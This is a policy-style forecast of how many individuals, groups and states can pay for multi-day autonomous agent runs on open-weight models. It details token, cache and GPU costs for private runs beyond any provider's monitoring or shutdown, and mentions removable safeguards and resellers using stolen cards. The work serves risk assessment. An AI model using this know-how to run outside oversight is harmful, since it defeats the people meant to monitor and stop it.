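# Forecasting how many actors can afford to run AI agents unsupervised for days

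## What the forecast asks and how it is built

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, acting, reading the result and acting again. Some agents now work for several days at a time without a person directing them. When such an agent runs on a model that anyone can download, and on machines the user controls, no AI company can observe it or switch it off. This forecast estimates how many individuals, groups and states can pay for such runs. The estimate depends mostly on what a run costs now, how fast that cost falls, when a good enough model becomes downloadable, and how much money different actors have.

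### Agents, tokens and open weights

Language models read and write text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word, and companies that sell access to models charge per million tokens. A model alone only produces text. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on security policies for agents, defines an agent as a model paired with tools, which are functions that gather information, such as reading an email, or change something, such as making a bank transfer. A control program called the harness runs the agent in a loop. At each step, it sends the model the task and the history of earlier tool calls and results, and the model outputs either the next call or a signal that the task is finished. Because the model reads the history again at every step, an agent reads far more tokens than it writes.

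The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a low-autonomy agent as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints and a high-autonomy agent as one that decides and executes on its own. A multi-day run, defined here as 72 hours or more of clock time without human input, is at the high end of that scale. Such runs already happen. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the release notes for one of the Chinese company's downloadable models, reports that an engineering team there used an agent that operated autonomously for five days, monitoring systems and responding to incidents. AgentPTB's *kimi*, a published run record, covers 100 hours of work by an agent built on the later Kimi K3. A supervisor restarted the agent each cycle, and when a cycle began with an empty conversation, the agent used a log it had written to determine its progress. A run can therefore continue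 even when its full history doesn't fit in the model's memory.

Agents that run for the same length of time can cost different amounts, since one watching over servers, for example, probably spends much of its time waiting. The worked example, called the reference run, therefore assumes a steady rate of 100 output tokens per second for 72 hours, with 25 input tokens read for each output token. Over the whole run, the agent writes 25.92 million tokens and reads 648 million.

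An open-weight model has weights, the parameters that determine its output, that are free for anyone to download. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in November 2026. Its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the commands for installing the serving software and starting the model.

### Why runs without a provider are a separate concern

A company that hosts a model can monitor and limit usage, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The developer also cannot recall it. Sharing sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that motivated actors can still obtain copies that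 others have stored or posted elsewhere. Users can trivially disable safeguards released with the weights, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and people have already trained thousands of open-weight variants specifically to operate without them.

Most of a developer's influence over an open-weight model thus comes before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. After release, developers can watch for abuse on comparable hosted systems or use embedded fingerprints to help trace modified copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concedes that such indirect monitoring does not make up for the lack of direct monitoring.

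Misusing a chatbot takes a person's time, because someone has to read each answer and decide what to ask next. An agent that works alone for three days takes over much of that labour, so what one person can attempt is limited less by their time and more by their money. This is the main reason for counting actors by budget.

An actor who uses an open-weight model can still depend on a provider. In a hosted run, the actor buys tokens from a company that serves the model to many customers and can close the actor's account. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same point about states, which replace a dependence on hardware with a dependence on a platform when they buy cheap tokens from a foreign provider. In a private run, the actor rents or owns the hardware and needs no model provider. The owner of rented hardware can still end the lease, so only a run on owned hardware is entirely beyond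 a supplier's reach. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, makes a similar distinction between infrastructure that an actor controls and infrastructure that a third party can withdraw.

### Paying, access, skill and intent

To carry out a harmful multi-day run, an actor must be able to pay for it, get access to the model, know how to run it, and want to do it. Actors often meet some of these conditions but not others.

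Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights on July 27. For those eleven days, anyone with a credit card could buy the model's output, but outside developers could not inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) observed. Short of buying the company, they could not have paid for a private run. K3.1 Pro also went on sale before its weights were available. Sales began on October 23, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on November 5.

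*Beyond Release* (2025) divides access to a model into resourcing, usability and utility. A user without suitable hardware lacks the resourcing to run a model, even if the model file is free to download.

Zhang's scale rates actors by their skill with AI. A "basic" actor prompts a model through an existing interface, an "intermediate" one deploys and controls a model independently, and an "advanced" one builds autonomous workflows around it. A private multi-day run probably takes less skill than the advanced level implies, and the requirement is probably falling, because free harnesses such as OpenClaw and Hermes supply much of the workflow. Zhang's scheme treats expertise in the field where the harm would occur, such as biology, as a separate attribute, along with money, organisation, infrastructure and the time an actor can devote to a plan. Intent is not among the six attributes because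 the taxonomy assumes the actor is hostile and describes what it could do.

An actor with enough money can hire skilled people, so a forecast that treats money and skill as wholly separate will undercount rich actors with no technical staff.

### What has to be fixed before anyone can count

The number of actors who can afford a multi-day run depends on what the agent must be able to do by the end. A small, nearly free model can loop for 72 hours and accomplish nothing, so the question must specify a capability level.

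It also needs a date, because prices can change within months. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, with a discount for text that the provider had recently processed (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). By October, the upgraded K3.1 Pro cost $2 and $10, a third less (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

How the model is run matters even more. A million output tokens of K3.1 Pro cost $10. To run K3, a model of the same size, on private hardware, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run. At roughly $40,000 each, Zhang's figure for an Nvidia H100, 64 chips would cost about $2.6 million. Renting them for three days costs far less, and other chips have other prices, but the example shows that a student can afford to buy tokens from a model in the same year that only a well-funded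 organisation can afford to buy the chips to run it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Two concepts from earlier research describe how falling costs spread a capability. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked what would happen if machine learning needed less data. They distinguished an access effect, by which more actors reach any given level of performance, from a performance effect, by which each actor gets more out of the data it has. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, carried both over to computing power. In their model an actor invests *i* dollars. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, converts the dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, converts the operations into a performance level *p*:

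p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time, so the same investment *i* yields a higher *p* each year. This is the performance effect. The smallest investment needed to reach a fixed *p*, found by solving the equation for *i*, falls each year. This is the access effect.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. Pilz and colleagues also report that price performance doubled about every two years and that the computation needed for the same accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, those rates imply a fall in cost of 4 × 40, or about 160-fold, which is close to the observed fall given that the figures come from different datasets.

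The two effects work on all actors at once. In an illustration by Pilz and colleagues, a large investor reaches some "Capability X" first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and an individual reaches it last. By then the large investor has moved well beyond it.

Whether that lead matters depends on how one measures capability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compared a developer on a constant budget, whose effective computing power grows by a factor *a* each year through shared efficiency gains, with one that also spends more every year and so grows by a larger factor *b*. They call a performance metric *P* "meek" if the gap between the two,

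P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀),

shrinks to zero as the years *t* pass, where *C₀* is the computing power at the start. Every metric with an upper limit is meek, since both developers end up close to the limit. A metric without one is meek, under a mild condition on its growth, only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is very slow. The success rate on a fixed set of tasks cannot exceed 100%, so the small budget catches up in the end. The length of task that an agent can finish has no such ceiling, and there the lead can last. The framework extends to budgets for running models as well as training them. It concerns the long run, however, and gaps on meek metrics usually widen before they close.

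A count of actors is better suited to fixed capabilities, such as reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability, because more actors can afford them as the cost falls. When harm depends on outpacing a defender who is also improving, an actor has to keep paying for capabilities near the frontier, so falling prices may not increase the count.

### What changes when the weights are free

Pilz and colleagues wrote about the cost of training, and their basic model assumes that actors can use only the models they train themselves. They relax this assumption later in the paper, where they describe publishing a model's parameters as immediate and irreversible diffusion. When the weights are free, one developer pays for training and everyone else pays only to run the model. The same equation still applies, but *i* becomes spending on running the model. *f_h* still converts dollars into operations,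 and *f_a* now depends on how efficiently the software produces tokens and how good the best downloadable model is.

Running a released model takes far less money than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, which almost no one can afford. Access also widens differently. If actors have to train their own models, access widens gradually as costs fall. If weights are released, everyone who can pay for the hardware can privately run a model of that capability from the day of release, whereas before then only those who could train or steal an equivalent model could do so. Access then continues to widen gradually as chips get cheaper and smaller models catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) considers a user with a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens, who can run a model ten times larger if running costs fall tenfold.

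The owner of a trained model can reuse it but has to pay for each run. A budget that covers one run may not cover a campaign of twenty, so a forecast has to specify the assumed number of runs.

### The forecast as a chain

The forecast starts from the cost of one run. Dividing this by the probability of success gives the cost per success, provided that attempts are independent and cost the same whether or not they work. A price trend then carries that figure forward to a future date *t*, as *c(t)*. For private runs the count is close to zero until an open-weight model with the required capability comes out, which depends on the open-weight lag, the delay between a closed model and its downloadable equal. From that date on, the number of actors able to pay is

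A(t) = Σ nₖ × Sₖ(c(t))

where *nₖ* is the number of actors in class *k* (individuals, criminal groups, states and so on) and *Sₖ* is the share of that class whose budget is at least *c(t)*. Multiplying each term by the share of those actors who also have the skill, and then by the share of the remainder who have the intent, gives the number who might actually do it.

The shares for skill and intent have to be measured among the actors still in the count, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 groups can pay and 100 have the skill. About 10 groups have both if money and skill are unrelated, but 100 do if the groups that can pay are the same ones that have the skill.

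| Link | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Cost of a run | Data: published token prices and hardware prices. The number of tokens is an assumption. |
| Cost per success | Data for tasks that resemble existing tests, judgement for longer ones. |
| Projected cost | Data on past prices, judgement on whether the trend continues. |
| Date of open release | Data on past lags, judgement on what developers will choose to publish. |
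| Share of each class able to pay | Data on numbers and resources, judgement on how much an actor would commit. |
| Skill | Mostly judgement. |
| Intent | Almost entirely judgement. |

Even the links in the chain that rest on data are less certain than a price list suggests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) reports research in which the cost of running the same agent on the same task varied by a factor of up to 30. The reference run avoids this variation by fixing the number of tokens in advance, but this leaves uncertainty, in the next link, about whether the agent finishes its task within that number. Errors at the end of the chain are likely to be larger still. If estimates of intent differ by a factor of 100, so does the final number, however precise the cost estimate is. It makes sense to report the number of actors able to pay on its own, then apply skill and intent as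 separate, explicit assumptions.

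## Costing a run when tokens are bought from a provider

In a hosted run the actor pays for tokens and for the machine on which the agent carries out its commands. Providers set separate prices for text the model reads for the first time, text it has read recently (cached input) and text it writes. The cost of a run is therefore

C = I × pᵢ + K × pₖ + O × pₒ + M

where *I*, *K* and *O* are the numbers of new input, cached input and output tokens, each *p* is the matching price, and *M* is the cost of machines and paid tools.

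*M* is usually small. At an assumed $0.10 an hour, a modest cloud server adds $7.20 over 72 hours. Paid tools can add more. Moonshot AI's *API pricing* lists a fee of $0.004 per web search on top of the token charges, so 25,000 searches would add $100.

### Why agents reread their context

An agent rereads its history at every step because the model retains nothing between calls. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 steps the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has read 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, then 3,000 and so on, for a total of 5.05 million. If each of *n* steps adds *d* tokens, the agent reads *d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents fixing software bugs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mostly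 because of this rereading.

Over several days the history would outgrow what the model can read at once, so harnesses periodically replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, by baarse, analyses logs from a coding agent's 89-hour session in May and June 2026. The harness compacted the history 87 times during the session. The context typically reached about 244,000 tokens before a compaction, fell to about 26,000 afterwards, and was back up to 139,000 a hundred calls later.

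When compaction keeps the context within a range like this, total input tokens grow in proportion to the number of calls. The ratio of input to output is the average context length divided by the average output per call. The reference run's ratio of 25 to 1 would fit an agent that writes 4,000 tokens per call with 100,000 tokens in its context. The agent in baarse's logs had about 150,000 tokens in its context and wrote fewer than 200 per call, a ratio of about 775 to 1.

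### The discount for cached input

When a model reads text, the provider's servers compute intermediate results for every token. The provider can store these results and reuse them if the next request begins with the same text, which saves most of the computation. This suits agents well, because each request usually repeats the previous one with a little added at the end.

According to Moonshot AI's caching guide, the discount applies only to the part of a new request that matches the stored text from the first token onwards. Everything after the first difference counts as new, so a harness that puts the current time at the top of each request loses nearly the whole discount. Stored text expires after five minutes without use, though each reuse renews it for free. Customers can extend the limit to an hour by paying twice as much to store the text. Requests can also miss the cache because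 load balancing may send them to a cluster of machines that does not hold the stored results, as Moonshot AI explains in a support thread, *Cached tokens drop when tool has interleaved thinking*.

*Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a comparison by the billing-software company Solvimon, shows Kimi K3.1 Pro still at its launch prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on November 25, 2026, with cached input at $0.20 per million. Caching text for five minutes costs the same as reading it as new input, so the formula needs an extra term only if the customer chooses the one-hour option.

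### The reference run

With no caching, the reference run's 25.92 million output tokens cost $259 at $10 per million, and its 648 million input tokens cost $1,296 at $2 per million. The total is about $1,555, of which input tokens account for five-sixths.

If a share *h* of the input comes from the cache, each of those tokens costs $1.80 less per million, and the total becomes

C = $1,555 − $1,166 × h

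A realistic *h* is high but below 100%. If everything the agent writes goes back into its context, it reads each of those 25.92 million tokens once as new text, which accounts for 4% of the input. Tool results are also new when they arrive. From here on, the reference run assumes a cached share of 90%, which allows 1.5 tokens of tool results for every token the agent writes. The input then costs $117 for cached text and $130 for new text, and the whole run costs about $505.

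| Assumptions | Output tokens | Cost at Kimi K3.1 Pro prices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second, no caching | 25.9 million | $1,555 |
| 100 tokens per second, 50% of input cached | 25.9 million | $972 |
| 100 tokens per second, 90% cached | 25.9 million | $505 |
| 50 tokens per second, 90% cached | 13.0 million | $253 |
| 50 tokens per second, half the time spent waiting, 90% cached | 6.5 million | $126 |

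Models can generate text at about the assumed speed. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists 103 tokens per second for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But agents also wait for programs to compile and tests to finish, and the agent in baarse's logs averaged 13 output tokens per second over its 89 hours. The last two rows of the table may therefore describe a single agent's pace better than the first three.

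Waiting does not always save money, because the cache can expire. For example, an agent that monitors servers might wake every ten minutes with 200,000 tokens of context. Under the five-minute limit, the provider bills the full context as new text at each wake, which costs $0.40 each time, or $173 over 72 hours. With the one-hour option, rereading the context over the same period costs about $18.

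The choice of model matters about as much as the pace. With 90% of the input cached, the reference run would cost about $356 at the GLM-5.2 prices in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. DeepSeek is another Chinese developer of open-weight models, and at the V4-Pro prices in its *Models & Pricing*, the same tokens would cost $107 off-peak and $214 at peak. A run over three full weekdays would include 21 peak hours and cost about $138. Closed models near the frontier cost more. Solvimon lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, four times the Kimi K3.1 Pro rates.

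These comparisons assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, but some models need more than others for the same work. Solvimon cites measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which comparable tasks cost 50% to 70% more on Kimi K3 than on GPT-5.6, although the two models had similar prices per token.

### The AI Security Institute's figures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks that an agent has to attack without help. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The reference run uses 674 million tokens and costs $53 per 100 million at GLM-5.2's prices, close to AISI's $46.

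The costs for the two open-weight models, $46 and $1.19, differ almost 40-fold, mainly because of the price of cached input. An earlier DeepSeek price page lists V4-Pro at $0.435 per million tokens of new input, $0.87 for output and $0.003625 for cached input. GLM-5.2 costs $1.40, $4.40 and $0.26, which is about three times as much for new input, five times for output and 72 times for cached input.

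If AISI used those DeepSeek prices, at least 98% of the tokens in the $1.19 run must have been cached. A hundred million cached tokens would cost $0.36, and the other $0.83 would buy at most 1.9 million tokens of new input or about one million of output. The same mix would cost only $28 to $30 at GLM-5.2's prices, so the GLM-5.2 run probably involved more new text or more output. Prices explain roughly 25-fold of the 40-fold difference.

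AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual spending may have differed. It also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

The DeepSeek figures are out of date. DeepSeek (2026) introduced new prices on August 16, which raised the cached price of V4-Pro to $0.022 off-peak and $0.044 at peak, six and twelve times the earlier rate. AISI's $1.19 run would now cost between $3.40 and $4.10 off-peak and twice that at peak. The run would still be far cheaper than the others, but a forecast that started from $1.19 would be too low by a factor of three to seven.

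### How much token use varies

Bai and colleagues found the 30-fold variation between runs of the same task when they ran agents built on eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. That figure was an extreme. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so a twofold margin is more sensible for a budget.

Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents reopened and re-edited the same files much more often, which lengthened the context without making progress. All the models also used more tokens on problems none of them solved than on problems they all solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2, an older open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

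It is also hard to predict which tasks will be expensive. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a person, and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. On about 11% of the problems that experts expected to take more than an hour, agents used fewer tokens than on the average problem in the under-15-minute group. Agents also predicted their own token use poorly. Their predictions were usually too low, and the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39.

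These problems take much less time than a multi-day run. If a long run consists of many unrelated tasks, the expensive and cheap ones will partly offset each other, so the total cost should vary proportionally less than the cost of a single task. This offsetting doesn't happen if the agent spends two days stuck on one obstacle.

### Bills from runs that lasted days

The session in baarse's logs is the closest published match to a multi-day run by a single agent, although baarse does not say how often a person stepped in. The agent ran on GPT-5.5, read 3.31 billion tokens, 98.7% of them cached, and wrote 4.26 million, at an estimated cost of $1,976. That total is consistent with prices per million tokens of $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. At those prices, rereading cached text made up 83% of the cost.

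At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, the same tokens would cost $782, or $634 for 72 hours. The reference run costs $505, which is fairly close. It writes several times as much but rereads far less, and the two differences happen to roughly cancel out.

Teams of agents have cost much more to run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Carlini put Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended, with no active human intervention. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

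Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, used up to 64 agents at once to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust over 11 days. The work was less autonomous than Carlini's because Sumner monitored the agents on most of those days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Willison (2026) reports that the agents used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion of cached input and 690 million of output, worth about $165,000 at list prices. Cached text made up 92% of the input, close to the 90% assumed for the reference run. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, the same tokens would cost about $33,000.

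The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that 100 coding agents run by Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw harness, cost $1.3 million in a month, or $13,000 each. With optimisation, the bill would be $300,000, or $3,000 each. At the other end of the range, *What our AI agents actually cost (with receipts)* itemises what a small company spent on its eight agents in their first week. The total was $1,154.52, and individual agents ranged from $63 for a marketing agent to $261 for an engineering agent that had to read code and fix errors.

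The largest run with published figures is the one in which OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and the number of agents at roughly 10,000. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on that problem in 88 hours, and 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one OpenAI used. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, excluding input.

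| Run | Agents and length | Bill | Per agent, scaled to 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring (baarse) | 1 agent, 89 hours | $1,976 | $1,602 |
| Compiler (Carlini) | 16 agents, two weeks | Just under $20,000 | $268 |
| Bun (Sumner) | Up to 64 agents, 11 days | $165,000 | $703 |
| Steinberger's agents (The Next Web) | 100 agents, one month | $1.3 million | $1,300 |
| Small company | 8 agents, one week | $1,155 | $62 |
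| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | $6.5 million for output alone | $532 |

The last column shows each bill divided as if every agent had worked the whole time. Most agents probably did not, so one that never stopped would cost more than the table shows. Apart from the small company's agents, the figures fall between about $270 and $1,600, and most of the models used cost more per token than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A few hundred to a few thousand dollars is a reasonable range for one agent working for three days at 2026 prices.

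### Common errors

Some estimates count only output. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes an agent that writes 100 tokens per second, as in the reference run, but treats the cost of input as roughly zero because of caching. This may fairly approximate the work done by the provider's chips, but customers still pay for cached tokens. Output accounts for $259 of the reference run's $505 total, or about half. For the session in baarse's logs, it accounts for $128 of $1,976, so an estimate based only on output would be too low by a factor of more than 15.

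Ignoring the cache discount causes the opposite error. It triples the estimated cost of the reference run and would put the bill for baarse's session at about $16,700 instead of $1,976. The error grows as the context gets longer and each reply gets shorter.

Subscription prices can understate the cost of a run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* lists monthly plans from $19 to $199. Three days of the most expensive plan cost about $20, which makes the reference run look 25 times cheaper than it is. Providers price subscriptions for a person typing at human speed. The Next Web notes that a fleet of agents uses far more than any plan covers, and that either the provider or the customer pays the difference. Someone could do part of a run on a subscription, but a forecast should not assume that the provider will keep subsidising continuous use.

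List prices can also overstate what some actors pay. Willison describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, apparently based mostly in China, who sell access to models at large discounts. The resellers get this access by abusing free trials, routing requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots and, in some cases, using stolen credit cards. For a criminal group willing to buy from them, the list price is closer to an upper limit on what it would pay.

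## Costing a run on rented or owned hardware

In a private run, the actor pays for chips by the hour, whether or not the agent keeps them busy. The cost depends on how many chips the model needs, how fast they produce tokens and how many agents share them.

### Fitting the model in memory

Accelerators work fastest on data in their own memory, so a group of chips normally has to hold all of a model's weights at once, plus working space for the agent's context. The minimum number of chips is

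N = (P × b + K) / m, rounded up

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the bytes per parameter, *K* the memory for context and *m* the memory of one chip.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at about 4 bits, or half a byte, each. That comes to 1.4 terabytes, which would require 18 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting memory for context. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so by this calculation the model would need three servers. In March 2026, H100 contracts cost $2.00 to $2.70 per chip-hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At the midpoint of $2.35, renting three servers for 72 hours would cost $4,061.

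This estimate is too low. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on H100s the day after the model's release and described the setup in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The download was 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot AI keeps some components at higher precision. The serving software also splits each layer evenly across the chips, so the number of chips must divide both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. That rules out 24 chips, because 24 does not divide 7,168. Sixteen divides both, but each chip would have to hold 98 gigabytes, which is more than an H100's memory. The smallest workable number is 32 chips, or four servers, which would cost $5,414 at the same rate.

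A single agent's context adds little to the memory needed. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers store a fixed amount of data regardless of context length, and only the other 24 store something for every token. In Hyperstack's deployment, 140,352 tokens took 3.62 gigabytes on each chip. A context of 100,000 tokens, typical of the reference run, would take about 2.6 gigabytes per chip.

Newer chips have more memory, so Moonshot AI's K3 needs fewer of them. The K3 deployment guide for SGLang, a free program for serving models, specifies 32 H100s, 16 H200s, 16 B200s or 8 B300s. Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more accelerators, but that advice is probably meant for companies with many customers.

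### Renting the chips for three days

H100s rented for $2.74 per chip-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November rates for the newer B200 and B300 chips.

| Chips for K3 | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 72 hours |
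|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | $2.74 | $6,313 |
| 16 B200s | $9.52 | $10,967 |
| 8 B300s | $10.85 | $6,250 |

In October, Thunder Compute's *nvidia b300 pricing* (2026) listed B300 prices from $7.10 per chip-hour at Modal to $17.80 at Amazon's cloud service. At those prices, the same three days would cost between $4,090 and $10,253.

The H100s and B300s cost about the same in total, but the H100s are slower. Hyperstack's 32 H100s generated only 5.8 tokens per second for a single request. The servers communicated over ordinary Ethernet, and H100s must convert K3's 4-bit weights before calculating with them. At that speed, the reference run's 25.92 million output tokens would take 52 days and cost about $109,000. A user who posted results on Moonshot AI's download page reached 16.8 tokens per second with 16 H200s.

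A server with eight B300s generated 101 tokens per second for a single request in *kimi k3 dgx b300 inference benchmark* (2026), a test by Openzeka, a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware. One such server is therefore just fast enough to keep up with the reference run. Running it privately would cost about $6,250, 12 times the $505 cost of the hosted run.

Speculative decoding can reduce the private cost. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Openzeka's server reached 188 tokens per second this way, fast enough to write the reference run's output in 38 hours for about $3,320. On 16 GB300 chips, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports a larger gain, from 118 to 370 tokens per second, and LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, reports one from 113 to 423. According to the SGLang guide, the benefit shrinks as prompts get longer, so an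 agent with a long context would gain less.

An actor with enough money may still be unable to get chips. SemiAnalysis lists H100s rented without a contract as sold out from February to April 2026. Hyperstack paid only $2 per chip-hour by using spare capacity, which the company can reclaim at any time. An agent on such machines has to save its progress so that it can resume elsewhere.

### Reading, writing and memory bandwidth

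A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the input. The chips process many tokens in parallel, so they use each weight they fetch from memory for thousands of tokens, and the speed of prefill is limited by how fast they can calculate.

In the second stage, called decode, the model writes one token at a time. The chips have to fetch the weights again for every token and do little arithmetic with them each time. The limit is then memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from a chip's memory to its processing units. For a single request,

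tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes fetched per token

If several agents generate text at the same time, the chips can fetch the model's weights once for all of them, but they have to fetch each agent's stored context separately.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* turns this into a model of Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack serves *B* requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 4 bits per parameter the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory moves 576 terabytes per second, so one fetch takes 0.87 milliseconds. For the whole batch, the times in milliseconds are roughly

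calculation while reading = 1.0 × B

calculation while writing = 0.3 × B

memory traffic while writing = 868 + 0.5 × B

The fixed 868 milliseconds is the time needed to fetch the weights 1,000 times, once per output token. Memory traffic during reading is negligible. Because the rack can read new requests while it waits for memory, the total time is about the larger of all the calculation and all the memory traffic:

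T = max(1.3 × B, 868 + 0.5 × B)

Additional requests add almost no cost as long as memory traffic is the limit. With Epoch AI's unrounded figures, calculation becomes the limit at about 870 requests. For inputs of 25,000 tokens, this happens at 130 requests, because attention calculations grow quickly with context length.

Real systems fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 tests of the similar Kimi K2.5 and found that chips achieved 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per output token. With these corrections,

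T = max(1.3 × B / 0.65, (868 + 0.5 × B) / 0.30) + 5,000

Even the corrected model may overestimate throughput for a full rack. Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 output tokens per second, which includes speculative decoding, is about 5,600 per chip. *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300*, from SemiAnalysis, reports 3,504 tokens per second per chip on requests of the same size, and that figure appears to count input as well as output. Epoch AI's calibration relied on tests of systems much smaller than a full rack.

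### Sharing a machine among agents

The same equations can be adapted to the reference run. A context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 3.3 gigabytes in Kimi K2.6, so each additional agent adds that much memory traffic per token. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed GB200s from $6.22 per chip-hour. At that price, a full rack costs about $32,200 for 72 hours.

| Agents on the rack | Tokens per second for each agent | Cost per agent |
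|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | $32,200 |
| 10 | 124 | $3,220 |
| 100 | 102 | $322 |

A hundred agents can therefore share the rack, each still writing at the reference run's speed. The table shows how much of the rack's capacity a single agent would leave unused, though no one would rent a rack for one agent, since the model fits on far fewer chips.

Sharing saves less on a small server, because more agents need more weights to be fetched. Most of Kimi K3's weights are in 896 groups called experts, and each token uses only 16 of them. A single request needs few of the weights at each step, but 64 requests would together need about 68% of the experts if each request's experts were chosen at random. Openzeka's tests on eight B300s, without speculative decoding, show the effect. The last column gives the cost of writing 25.92 million tokens, with machine time priced at $10.85 per chip-hour.

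| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each | Cost of the reference run's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | $6,190 |
| 4 | 293 | 73 | $2,130 |
| 16 | 703 | 44 | $889 |
| 32 | 1,126 | 35 | $555 |
| 64 | 1,759 | 27 | $355 |

With 64 requests, the cost per token falls 17-fold, but each agent would need 11 days to write what the reference run writes in three. Speculative decoding cut the server's total output at 64 requests from 1,759 to 717 tokens per second. It did help with four requests, where each agent wrote 99 tokens per second. Four agents sharing the server could therefore each complete the reference run for about $1,560.

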